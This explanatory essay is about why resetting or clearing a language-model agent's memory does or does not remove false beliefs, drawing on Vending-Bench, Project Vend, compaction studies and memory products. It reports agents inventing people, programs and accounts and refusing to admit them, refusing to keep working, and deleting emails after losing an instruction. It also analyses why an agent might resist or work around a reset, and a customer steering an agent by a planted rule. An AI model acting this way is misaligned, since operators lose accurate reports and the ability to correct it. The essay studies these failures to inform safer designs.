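Suppose each fresh session of the purchasing agent has a 30% chance of misreading the notice. A single reset will then probably fix the problem, with a 70% chance of a correct reading. But if the company starts a new session every morning, the chance that at least one of ten misreads the notice is 97%, and one bad session is enough to cancel the orders again. The operators therefore need to correct what the agent reads as well as clear its memory. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory* argues for leaving old tool records out of new sessions, since they can push an agent towards repeating its earlier path. Leaving them out would make the purchasing agent less likely to copy Monday's steps, but it could still misread the notice.

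A reset works much better when nothing outside the context supports the belief. If the agent had reached its conclusion only through a long and confused conversation, clearing that conversation would remove both the belief and its cause.

### Choosing when to reset

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) distinguishes episodic tasks from continuing ones. Episodic tasks suit cases where people can restore the environment, can say in advance when to do so, and don't care about rewards after that point. A video game usually meets all three conditions. The paper gives managing inventory, recommending content and managing investments as examples of tasks where nobody can restore the environment.

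The purchasing agent's work is of this kind. If the company places five orders a day and each takes 20 days to arrive, about 100 orders are open at any moment, and the company could wait years for a day with no open orders. An oracle's operators control when anyone reads its answer, so they can reset it before then. The purchasing agent's belief was false from the start, but nobody knew until the next day.

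People can still impose an end on an autonomous agent's session. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an open-ended coding agent whose developers wanted it to run on its own for tens of hours. Even with its conversation summarised as it grew, the agent became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops where it did nothing useful. The developers found that resetting the session every hour helped. Five minutes before each reset, the software prompted the agent to update its memory files, which stayed in its workspace for the next session.

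This is good evidence that a task without a natural end can survive resets at arbitrary times. The developers could choose the hour freely because the agent had no suppliers waiting for replies. An hourly reset would not have saved the castings, since cancelling three orders takes a minute. If the purchasing agent had written in its memory files that Northgate was bankrupt, the next session would have started with the same mistake.

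Wan and colleagues also found that resets at random times can help robots, although their resets restored the robot's position, not its memory. In one simulation, a humanoid learning to stand up stayed in a poor position for long periods, though it was physically able to leave. Occasional random resets got it out of that position, and training with random resets generally gave much better results across the tasks they tested.

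An agent can sometimes get out of such a position without a reset. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, studied a simulated arm that often failed to learn without regular resets because it stayed still or got stuck at the limit of its joint. In further tests, including one on a real robot, they made the robot's actions more random whenever its performance stalled or fell, which recovered much of the lost performance. Extra randomness would be a poor remedy for an agent that sends orders to suppliers, but operators could ask it to check a different source when it seems to be stuck.

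### Reasons to avoid or prepare for a reset

In theory, an agent cares about a reset if its goal covers what happens afterwards. Let W be how well it expects its goal to turn out if it continues, R how well if operators reset it, and k what it would cost to prevent the reset. An agent that simply maximises its goal prefers to prevent the reset when

W − R > k.

If the agent's reward ends with the episode and doesn't depend on when the episode ends, W and R are equal and the agent has no reason to interfere.

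Suppose the purchasing agent's goal is to keep the factory supplied all year. It is 90% sure that Northgate is bankrupt, and it expects that a reset version of itself would reinstate the orders. If Northgate is bankrupt, this would cause a shortage costing $50,000. The agent therefore expects the reset to cost about $45,000, ignoring the small saving if it is wrong about Northgate, and so has a reason to resist the reset that would correct its false belief.

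The agent could prepare for the reset more easily than it could prevent it. It could mark Northgate as "do not use" in the supplier database, where the next session would find it. The agent wouldn't need a desire to survive to do this, since a careful employee who believed the same thing would also leave a warning. DeChant proposes that people should be able to delete an agent's memories and that the agent should not be able to edit them. These rules would protect the agent's own memory but not the supplier database, which the agent needs access to for its job.

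An agent gains from being reset if R is larger than W, so the theory doesn't imply that every such agent will resist. Farrahi and Mahmood saw this in a simulated one-legged robot that was supposed to hop forwards. The simulator stood the robot up after each fall, and they let its reward continue past the fall. The robot learned to dive forwards and fall repeatedly, because diving was faster than hopping and so earned more reward per step. Removing a constant part of the reward and deducting 500 points for each fall made it learn to hop.

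Wan and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulated robots and video games. When rewards after a reset counted, the agents learned to accept more resets in exchange for higher rewards. Raising the penalty for a reset made resets rarer and sometimes increased the total reward. Training can therefore teach a system to seek or avoid resets, depending on the penalty. But the agents kept what they had learned when the simulator reset them, so the results don't show how an agent would treat losing its memory.

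The experiments above show more about current language models' abilities than about their motives. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* prepared for its resets, but it was following the software's instructions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate had shared messages on an unapproved outside board. Neither case tested whether an agent would act to avoid losing its memory. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent the same work many times and warning it of a reset in half of the runs. If it copied files elsewhere or delayed the reset only after a warning, without being instructed to, that would be evidence of a motive. Researchers would also have to check whether it was just trying to help the next session finish the job.

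### Tasks that split into short episodes

One objection is that many agents don't need to work continuously. An agent that sorts invoices, translates documents or answers unrelated customer questions can start afresh for each one. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a robot sorting rubbish in a facility, where the setting can provide fresh attempts with little human effort. An agent that fixes software can work on a copy of the code, and operators can discard both the copy and the agent's context if the repair goes wrong. An agent can also propose an action and leave somebody else to carry it out.

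The pump company could split its purchasing in this way. For each order, a program would give a fresh agent the current prices, delivery dates and engineers' warnings. The agent would recommend a supplier, a person would approve or reject the recommendation, and the operators would then wipe the agent. The wipe would erase nothing the task needs, and the agent could not cancel an order by itself. Each episode would have a clear end, and if training rewarded only the current recommendation, the agent would have little reason to care about the next one.

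The false belief could still return, because every new agent would have the same weights and might find the same notice. But the person approving orders would have only five to review each day, so they would probably spot several strange recommendations against the same supplier and could correct the notice in the program's data before anyone cancelled an order.

Short episodes help only if each one starts clean. The robots in Wu and colleagues' experiment had tasks of just 80 steps, yet they learned almost nothing when the table went 32 tasks without a reset. A hundred short purchasing episodes that share a mailbox and a supplier database can affect each other in the same way. The company would have to control what each episode changes in the mailbox and database, for example by giving agents read-only access to the database.

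Some tasks lose too much when divided into episodes. Sharma and colleagues describe a robot that has to keep a home clean, so its performance depends on the state of the home throughout the robot's working life, not on any single cleaning. Managing investments is also continuous, and so is negotiating with a supplier for weeks. The supplier remembers every offer, so an agent that forgot the earlier ones could offer to pay more than a price it had already refused.

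## How false beliefs form and last in language-model agents

The designers of Armstrong's Kennedy denier built its false belief into its prior. The purchasing agent instead formed its belief about Northgate by misreading a notice. The false beliefs that researchers have seen in working language-model agents also mostly began with something the agent read, misread or made up, and some lasted for hundreds of messages.

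### Changing a model's answers

Geng and colleagues compared a model's stated beliefs and behaviour before and after one of four activities that added text to its context.

In two of the four activities, another model tried to change the tested model's position. In the first, the two models debated, each defending one side. In the second, the other model spent up to ten rounds trying to persuade the tested model with a fixed technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. The questions covered 30 requests that a model might refuse as unsafe and 30 moral dilemmas. In the remaining two activities, the tested model read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched a political topic online, then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion.

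The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model switched sides, first in what it said and then in what it did.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Online research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 / 41 | 73 / 43 | 14 / 10 | 2 / 10 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25 / 40 | 27 / 38 | 18 / 18 | 11 / 15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24 / 18 | 24 / 19 | 7 / 16 | 5 / 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44 / 24 | 38 / 25 | 12 / 9 | 10 / 8 |
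| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13 / 26 | 10 / 24 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27 / 23 | 11 / 25 |

Each question had two possible answers, so a model that answered at random both times would switch half the time. GPT-5 switched in 73% of cases when the other model presented facts, which means it was moving towards the persuader's side and not just answering inconsistently. The smaller figures for reading and research are harder to interpret, because a model's answers vary anyway and the main results include no comparison with models that answered twice without reading or research in between.

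In the persuasion tests, the models' stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. An operator who checked only what a model said might therefore conclude too early that the model had stopped changing.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether particular sentences caused the shifts. For ten of the political questions, they blanked out the sentences in each text closest in meaning to the question. Grok 4 switched its answer in 90% of trials after reading the complete conservative texts, and just as often with the 200 most relevant sentences missing. They conclude that the overall framing of a long text matters more than any specific information. But Grok 4 also switched in 90% of trials when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences from those texts. Either part of the text was enough to change its answer, so deleting the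 passages that mention a disputed subject may not undo the shift.

A shift in a model's position may not be an error. Moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer, and a model that never changed its position after reading a book would be ignoring whatever evidence the book contained. Some of GPT-5's changes may have been improvements. Claude 4 Sonnet often refused the unsafe requests, and Geng and colleagues think this made it more likely to convince its partner that a request was harmful. They measured how easily a model's position changes, but not whether it ends up closer to the truth. The practical concern is that two users could get different advice from the same model because of what it read beforehand.

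They did not clear the context afterwards and ask the questions again, so the expectation that the model would return to its original answers is inferred from their definition and was not tested. They asked the second set of questions immediately after the activity, so they did not measure how long a shift would last if the model went on to other work.

### Following a user's beliefs

An assistant that talks to the same person for months can also hold a false belief about what that person thinks. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests this with 2,400 series of conversations, each with 10 to 50 sessions. The simulated users talk about health, politics, personal values or products. In some sessions they change their minds because of new evidence, and in others they contradict something they said earlier or come under conversational pressure without new evidence.

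The model reads a session and estimates the user's views as numbers between −1 and 1. Human annotators supply the correct values. If b(t) is the user's real position after session t and e(t) is the model's estimate, the accuracy of an update after new evidence is

1 − |e(t) − b(t)| / |b(t−1) − b(t)|.

Suppose a user's support for a treatment falls from 0.8 to 0.2 after they read a study. A model that estimates 0.3 scores 0.83, while one that keeps the old value of 0.8 scores 0.

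Myakala and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one setting, the model saw only the current session. In the other, it also saw the five most relevant earlier sessions, which software retrieved.

| Measure | What a high score means | Average change with retrieved sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Belief revision accuracy | The model follows changes caused by evidence | +0.09 |
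| Contradiction resolution rate | The model notices contradictions and tries to reconcile them | +0.07 |
| Drift coherence score | The model's estimate stays stable without new evidence | +0.01 |
| Evidence sensitivity index | The model updates more often with new evidence than without it | +0.08 |

Retrieved memory made almost no difference to drift, as measured by the drift coherence score. Myakala and colleagues infer that drift is a problem of judgement, since a model can retrieve what a user used to believe and still nudge the user away from it. Their experiment does not support that explanation, because the conversations were written in advance and the tested models could not influence the users.

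The drift score is also flawed. It is 1 minus the similarity between the directions in which the model's estimate and the user's real belief moved. If the user's belief stayed the same, its movement is zero and the published formula gives a perfect score whatever the model did. If the belief moved slightly, a model that followed it exactly would get the worst score. The evidence sensitivity index is more informative. It is how often the estimate changed noticeably with new evidence minus how often it did so without new evidence. The index rose for all seven models when they could see earlier sessions, which suggests that memory helped a little.

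The setting without retrieval resembles a reset after every session, and it made the models somewhat less accurate in following the user. *BeliefShift* did not test whether clearing the context restored a model's own beliefs.

### An agent that thought its business had closed

Opinion questions give a model little chance to act on a mistake. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a small simulated vending machine business to run. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day to operate the machine, ordered stock by email and told a second agent when to fill the machine. It could see the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history and save notes in three databases. Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times.

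Most breakdowns began with the same mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and that morning the agent assumed the goods had arrived. When it told the second agent to stock the machine, it got an error because the goods would not arrive until later that day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents often looked for a more dramatic explanation.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made this mistake and also misremembered the rules, believing that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team that did not exist, then announced that it was closing. The simulation had no way to close the business, so the daily fee continued, and the agent reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the software prompted it to keep working, it replied that the business was dead and only the police could handle the matter. It kept refusing and later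 stopped answering. The run ended more than 800 messages after it announced the closure.

Armstrong's denier treats films of the shooting as proof of a conspiracy. This agent similarly treated its fee as evidence of theft, though the charge was good evidence that the business was still open. Unlike the denier, the agent had no prior of zero that forced it to interpret the evidence this way. The same model operated the business at a profit in other runs.

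A run by Claude 3.5 Haiku lasted much longer in simulated time. The agent checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money without sending anything. It wrote to the supplier every day and shortened its refund deadline from 30 days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50 for the loss of its business. It later put its damages at $54,520.50 and said the dispute had lasted 124 days. Meanwhile, the goods were in storage and the daily fee used up its cash.

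Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run. It declared that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It then began writing a story about an agent that listlessly checks its inbox. While writing, it noticed the date on an email it had already seen and worked out that the goods had arrived after it first tried to stock the machine. It filled the machine and made some sales, more than 800 messages after declaring failure.

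A full context does not seem to explain these breakdowns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling on average 51 days after its context first filled up, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its context filled up. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

Backlund and Petersson did not test whether clearing an agent's context during a breakdown would help it recover. Their setup did continually remove the oldest text, since the agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens. By the end of Haiku's run, its one early stock check had almost certainly dropped out of view, but the belief it caused remained, now based on the agent's own emails about the missing goods.

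Each new run also fully resets both the agent and its world. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased the value of its business in three of five runs, so a fresh start would often have prevented the breakdown. But several models made the same mistake about deliveries, so a fresh agent could make it again. A new run also starts with an empty inbox, while an agent wiped in the middle of a breakdown would still find its own closure notice and letters to the FBI. Researchers could test the effect of a wipe by making three copies of an agent during a breakdown, then clearing only the context of one, clearing the context and notes of another, and letting the third continue.

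### Invented people and accounts in real shops

The AI safety company Andon Labs, which built Vending-Bench, also worked with Anthropic on a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop from a fridge and some baskets in the company's office for about a month in 2025. For part of that time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

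On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the television series The Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it could not wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

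Claudius then noticed that it was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which security staff told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After telling employees about the meeting, Claudius stopped claiming to be a person and went back to work.

The episode lasted about a day, and a second false belief ended it. The denier in Armstrong's essay recovers similarly, by accepting a miracle that fits everything it sees and lets it make normal forecasts. Judging by Claudius's work alone, anyone would have thought the problem was solved, but its notes now contained a meeting that had not happened. Anthropic does not know what started the episode or exactly how Claudius recovered. Anthropic did not report clearing the context, so this case provides no evidence on whether a reset would have worked.

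Andon Labs later ran seven vending machines in the offices of technology companies. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents sometimes gave customers false information about their orders because the correct information had dropped out of the context or they failed to check. They usually apologised and corrected themselves when challenged.

One agent, running on GPT-5, claimed to have a program that filled an Amazon shopping basket and waited for a person to approve the purchase. When an employee doubted this, the agent invented a name for the program and a list of its inputs. Even after he threatened to replace its model or shut it down, it agreed only to stop using the program and never admitted that the program didn't exist.

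It is difficult to tell whether that agent believed what it said. In another case, the agent's written reasoning provides better evidence. When someone from Andon Labs asked who made sure that prices were fair, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b described a pricing team that did not exist. Asked for names, it noted in its reasoning that it had none and should not make up real ones, then gave four. This looks more like making something up to satisfy the person asking than like a false belief. But a later session could come to believe the claim if it found those names in its records, because it would have no obvious reason to doubt them.

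### A missing item in a video game

Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models describes an agent playing an early Pokémon game. In that game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, he wants a special item called tea instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused the two versions several times and spent many hours looking for tea, which did not exist in the game it was playing.

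This belief probably came from training, where the model must have learned about the remake. Clearing the context would not remove that knowledge, so the agent could make the same mistake the next time it met the guard. In a second run, the developers told the model to play as a newcomer and ignore what it already knew about the game. This seems to have prevented several such errors, though not all.

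Other false beliefs in the game came from the agent's own records. The report calls it *context poisoning* when false information about the game gets into many parts of the context, including the agent's goals and its summary of progress. The agent could pursue an impossible goal for a long time because each part of the record seemed to confirm the others. The report does not compare this behavior with a fresh start from the same point in the game.

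### Which failures have faded

Newer agents are much better at running these businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the simulation, which lasts a year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* quotes Andon Labs as saying that the best models no longer struggle to stay coherent over a long run. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 ended its simulated year with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for the previous best model. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a good strategy could earn far more, $63,000.

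In another version, which *AutoVend* (2026) lists as a successor to the original test, several agents compete, each with its own vending machine. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a contest between three current models, in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it, so an agent that trusted the proposal would have been wrong about its rival's prices.

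The remaining mistakes are more about other people's honesty and the market than about whether the business exists. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, which shows that a newer model can do worse than the one before it. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid more than $9,000 for a membership scheme. It also priced its cola well above its competitors' and would not lower the price when sales stopped, saying it was a premium brand. This resembles the older failures on a smaller scale, because the agent explained away evidence that its price was too high.

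Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the real shop also improved in its second phase, when weeks in which it lost money became rare. Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on 4.5 during this phase, but it also had better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item, so the newer models don't account for all of the improvement.

Claudius still believed people too easily. During a vote on a name for a second agent, which was to act as chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted the claim. When someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had become chief executive, and the people running the project had to give the job back to the agent. Having that agent supervise Claudius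 did not help much with such mistakes, as both ran on the same model and Anthropic found that they shared many of the same blind spots.

### Errors that come back as evidence

The purchasing agent became more confident after its reset because it read emails that its own mistake had caused and treated them as independent evidence. This can also happen without a reset, since an agent reads its earlier messages before writing the next one.

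The same process can make a claim persist after its source has disappeared. Suppose each message stays in view while the agent writes the next 40, and each visible mention of a false claim has a 5% chance of making the agent repeat it in each new message. Each mention then leads to an average of two more before it leaves view. If the mentions act independently, the claim has about an 80% chance of lasting indefinitely. At 2%, each mention leads to an average of 0.8 new ones, and the claim eventually disappears. If each message stayed in view for the next 80 instead, the same 2% would produce an average of 1.6 new mentions, and the claim could persist.

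These numbers are invented, but they suggest one reason why more context can make an agent perform worse. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history, and agents with more history did worse. They attribute this to the general difficulty language models have with long inputs. But they did not count how often the agents repeated false claims, so repeated false claims could also explain the result.

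Tone can escalate in the same way. Andon Labs found that many models used increasingly extreme language as they read their own messages and those of other agents. When staff took a while to handle some refunds, an agent acting as chief executive filled its reasoning with talk of nuclear catastrophe and created many pointless notes and tasks in the same style. A person or agent reading those notes would get a false idea of how serious the delay was.

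### Summaries that lose the doubt

When software replaces a long history with a summary, the main claim is more likely to survive than the reasons for doubting it. For example, "One notice suggests that Northgate may be bankrupt, but nobody has confirmed it" can become "Northgate is bankrupt". If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the caveat, the caveat has about a 35% chance of surviving ten summaries. Once it is gone, the agent has to look up the original source to recover it.

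Losing the source of a claim does similar damage. Suppose an agent initially gives a claim a 10% chance of being true. It might treat a customer's unsupported remark as twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises the chance to 18%. If the agent's summary presents the remark as an established fact, the agent might use a ratio of fifty instead of two, which raises the chance to 85%.

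None of the experiments described here measured this effect separately. The Pokémon agent's summaries contained false information, but the mistakes could have come first. Summaries can also limit shifts in a model's stated position. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 14% of cases after reading long texts and in only 2% after online research. Geng and colleagues point out that the research software mostly gave the model short excerpts and summaries, so it read less of the persuasive text.

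Notes affect an agent only if something puts them back into its context. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a detailed summary of each day but never reread any of them, so the summaries could not have corrected a false belief or carried an error forward.

### False entries from other people

An agent that reads emails, web pages and customer messages is reading text from people who may want to mislead it. If its software saves their claims as notes, the agent may later take them for things it found out itself. Unlike an ordinary mistake, such a *planted memory* comes from someone who may deliberately pick a claim the agent cannot easily check, and may supply more support for it if the agent becomes suspicious.

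A planted entry can also be an instruction that changes what the agent pays attention to. At one of Andon Labs' machines, a customer got an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to give customers scores for trust and business value in every message. Each message then gave the agent another example of the scores to copy, and it seemed to prioritize them over profit. During a "happy hour", it sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, gave him ten out of ten on both scores and called the deal an investment in the business. The agent cancelled its happy-hour orders only after somebody questioned whether the offer was financially viable and it asked Andon Labs for guidance.

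Andon Labs did not report whether the agent had saved the scoring rule in its notes or was just copying its recent messages. Clearing the context would have removed the rule if it existed only there. If the agent had saved the rule, the next session would have loaded it without the conversation that showed a customer had suggested it.

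## Clearing part of an agent's memory

Operators can try to remove a false belief without wiping everything the agent knows. Their measures range from ending the whole conversation to undoing a single action, but the belief can remain after any of them.

| Measure | What it removes | What survives | How a false belief gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session cap | The whole conversation | Saved memories | The user or a saved memory repeats it |
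| Handover note | The whole context | A note by the agent, and its files | The agent writes it in the note |
| Compaction | Most of the older text | A summary, often with the latest messages | The summary keeps the claim and drops the doubt |
| Readable beliefs | Everything except a short list of statements | The statements, often without the reasons for them | A guess becomes a plain statement |
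| Source tags and quarantine | Doubtful entries, or their influence | All other memories | A good source is wrong, or the agent misreads it |
| Rollback | Everything after a chosen point | Everything before it, and whatever the backup missed | It formed earlier, or in a place nobody restored |

Only a rollback can change anything in the outside world, and none of these measures normally changes the weights.

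### Session caps

The simplest measure is to limit the length of a conversation. In February 2023, Microsoft restricted its new Bing chatbot to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft explained in its announcement, *The new Bing & Edge*, that very long sessions can confuse the model and that clearing the context after each session would prevent this. Most users lost little, because the vast majority found their answer within 5 turns. Microsoft raised the limits to 6 and 60 a few days later (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*). The announcement didn't give the share of long conversations that went wrong, so it is hard to tell how much the cap helped.

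A cap this strict would make most agents useless. The purchasing agent could hardly compare six suppliers in five turns. Agent software usually lets the session continue and shortens its history instead. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this typically happens when the context window is 90 to 95% full. The trigger doesn't depend on the quality of the agent's beliefs. As context windows grow, an agent that makes a mistake in its first few minutes can rely on it for longer before anything is cleared.

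### Handover notes

A *handover note* is a summary that an agent writes for the next session before the software clears its context. An engineer at Anthropic describes using such notes with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on programming jobs that lasted hours. The model tended to finish its work too early when it estimated that its context was nearly full, which the engineer calls *context anxiety*. Summarising the conversation in place didn't stop this, but starting a fresh agent with a structured note did. This approach required extra software, used more tokens and added some delay.

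Claude Opus 4.5 largely lost the habit, so the engineer stopped using resets and ran each job as one continuous session with automatic compaction. The engineer based this decision on how well the agents worked. The account includes no measurements of false beliefs, so it doesn't show whether continuous sessions had more or fewer of them.

The main weakness of a handover note is that its author may hold the false belief. The agent in the next session may then have even less reason to doubt that belief, because it never saw the evidence. A missing note can also mislead. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of earlier work at Anthropic, describes sessions in which the agent ran out of context and left behind broken, undocumented code. In other sessions, the agent saw that some work was already done and wrongly declared the whole project finished.

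One remedy is to have a different agent check the work before the handover. The Anthropic engineer found that agents reliably praised their own work, and so added a second agent that opened the finished application in a browser and clicked through it as a user would. This agent judged the application instead of the builder's description of it. It needed a lot of tuning, because in early runs it found real faults and then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway.

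In one trial, the engineer asked for a program for making simple video games. An agent working alone produced one in which the characters didn't respond to the controls. A team of three agents, which planned, built and tested the program, produced one that worked but cost more than 20 times as much. The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the checking. For the purchasing agent, a check could be much cheaper, such as looking up Northgate's company number in the insolvency notice.

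### Compaction

Compaction also replaces the context with a summary, but the same session continues, and the software may compact it many times. *KVMem* (2026) sets out the basic limitation. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. Since a summary leaves things out, two different histories can have the same one:

C(H₁) = C(H₂).

The summary "Northgate is bankrupt" could be based on a single notice the purchasing agent read, or on that notice and a phone call to Northgate in which the agent heard that the firm had closed. An agent that sees only the summary cannot tell which.

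These losses often have little effect on whether an agent finishes its task. Salle and colleagues gave agents long tasks, such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding software, and compacted their contexts at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The threshold made little difference to how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, scored about 0.60 on the research papers with late compaction and 0.38 with the earliest. None of the four other methods tested consistently beat an ordinary summary, including one that saved the full history to a file the agent could reread. The researchers' explanation is that the agents could recover most of what they needed from their work, which was already on disk.

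Rules are harder to recover because they often exist only in the conversation. In the software task, the agents had three rules: write an original program, don't copy the existing one, and don't use the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these rules and the tenth left out 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain why they started.

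Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions. The summaries kept 81% of users' instructions overall. They dropped 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone, but only 6% of those about what to build.

An agent that has lost a rule can wrongly treat a forbidden action as permitted. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. By the researchers' counts, 28 of these were among the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction to wait, and 2 were among the 25 where the summary had kept it.

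Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining 13 may have occurred because some summaries had already rewritten the task as deleting emails, and restoring a missing fact doesn't necessarily correct a conclusion drawn without it.

Keeping the rules out of the summary process works better. In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, compaction preserved an average of 17% of users' constraints. Software that extracted the constraints separately and attached them to the summary preserved more than 90%. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar result with seven models. The models never broke a rule while it was in view, but they broke rules in 30% of trials after compaction. Repeating the rule word for word after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens, brought the rate back to zero.

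Chen also found that the model writing the summary mattered more than the model acting on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when using its own summaries and in 53% when using DeepSeek's (15 trials each). An operator who uses a cheaper model to write summaries should therefore test the two models together.

Waites uses the same approach for whole documents, which an agent or user can *pin* so that compaction leaves them unchanged. Pinning also preserves false statements. If somebody pinned "Northgate is bankrupt", the claim would stay at the top of the context through every compaction, whereas an ordinary message would eventually be summarized.

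Summaries may lose facts more often than they falsify them. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test in which 2,000 facts about medicines in Claude's context were compressed to about a 37th of their length. Claude then answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and said the information for the other 12 was gone. But 20 questions are too few to rule out a 10% rate of wrong answers, and the facts were isolated, with no doubts or reasons attached for a summary to drop.

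### Keeping beliefs in readable text

A long summary is hard to check. Software could instead keep an agent's main conclusions as a short list of statements, which a manager could read in a minute and correct. Some memory products, such as mem0 and LangMem, already extract "facts" from conversations and store them for later sessions.

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how these products store uncertain remarks. An agent controlled access to a computer system, and somebody mentioned that a user called Alice had been promoted to administrator, though she was only allowed to view files. Both products recorded the remark as fact in every trial, while a store that kept the original wording never did. With the mem0 record, the agent granted Alice every request that an administrator would be allowed to make.

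The same thing happened when the remark had once been true. If Alice lost her promotion in a later session that the memory product never received, the agent wrongly granted 69% of her requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. If the correction came in the same session, both products updated the record and the agent granted none of her requests.

Kwon then gave five models the same false claim in different words. Attributing the claim to a user substantially reduced wrong decisions only in Claude Haiku 4.5. Writing "probably" helped much more, reducing wrong approvals from 81% to zero in the two Claude models and to 24–40% in the other three. "Reportedly" had little effect on most models. The scenarios were small and constructed, so the percentages don't predict error rates in real offices, but the results suggest that a list of beliefs should preserve words that express doubt.

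The purchasing agent's entry about Northgate should therefore include a note that nobody has confirmed that the notice concerns the company's supplier. The note also shows the agent what to check in the next session.

Some newer methods rely less on readable text. *REMORY* (2026) adds learned numerical values to the ordinary summary to help a model continue as it would have with the full history. This improved two models' performance on long tasks. But if the full history contained a false belief, the values might carry it over too, and nobody could find it by reading the summary.

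### DeChant's principles

DeChant proposed four principles for agents' memories of past events:

1. People should be able to interpret the memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete them.
3. The memories should be in a format that people can separate from the rest of the system.
4. The agent should not be able to edit them.

He uses "interpretation" to mean that a user should be able to search the memories, ask whether an agent has ever done a certain thing, and compare one episode with another, as well as read a log. The third principle makes the second possible, because nobody can cleanly delete a memory whose parts are spread throughout a model.

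Adding a memory can be as useful as deleting one. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. When someone later asks it to bake cookies, it walks into the neighbour's flat and takes some sugar. It remembers the event accurately but hasn't understood that the owner asked permission first. The owner could delete the memory or add an example that includes asking for permission.

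The fourth principle is meant to keep the record accurate. If an agent's reward depends on what it reports from memory, it could earn more by changing the memory than by doing better work. DeChant accepts that something has to shape a memory when it is created, but wants the agent not to change it afterwards.

Compaction and memory products conflict with this principle because they let a model rewrite old records repeatedly. An operator could satisfy the principle by keeping the original record where the agent cannot change it and treating each summary as disposable. If a summary turned out to be wrong, people could write a new one from the original.

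DeChant also argues that an agent's own history is the easiest information to keep from it, because it isn't available on the internet. This depends on where the agent works, since the purchasing agent could reread its history in the company's mailbox.

### Source tags and quarantine

A source tag records where a memory came from, so the agent can treat a stranger's remark differently from a bank statement. A quarantine keeps a doubtful entry out of use until somebody confirms it. Both leave the rest of the memory intact.

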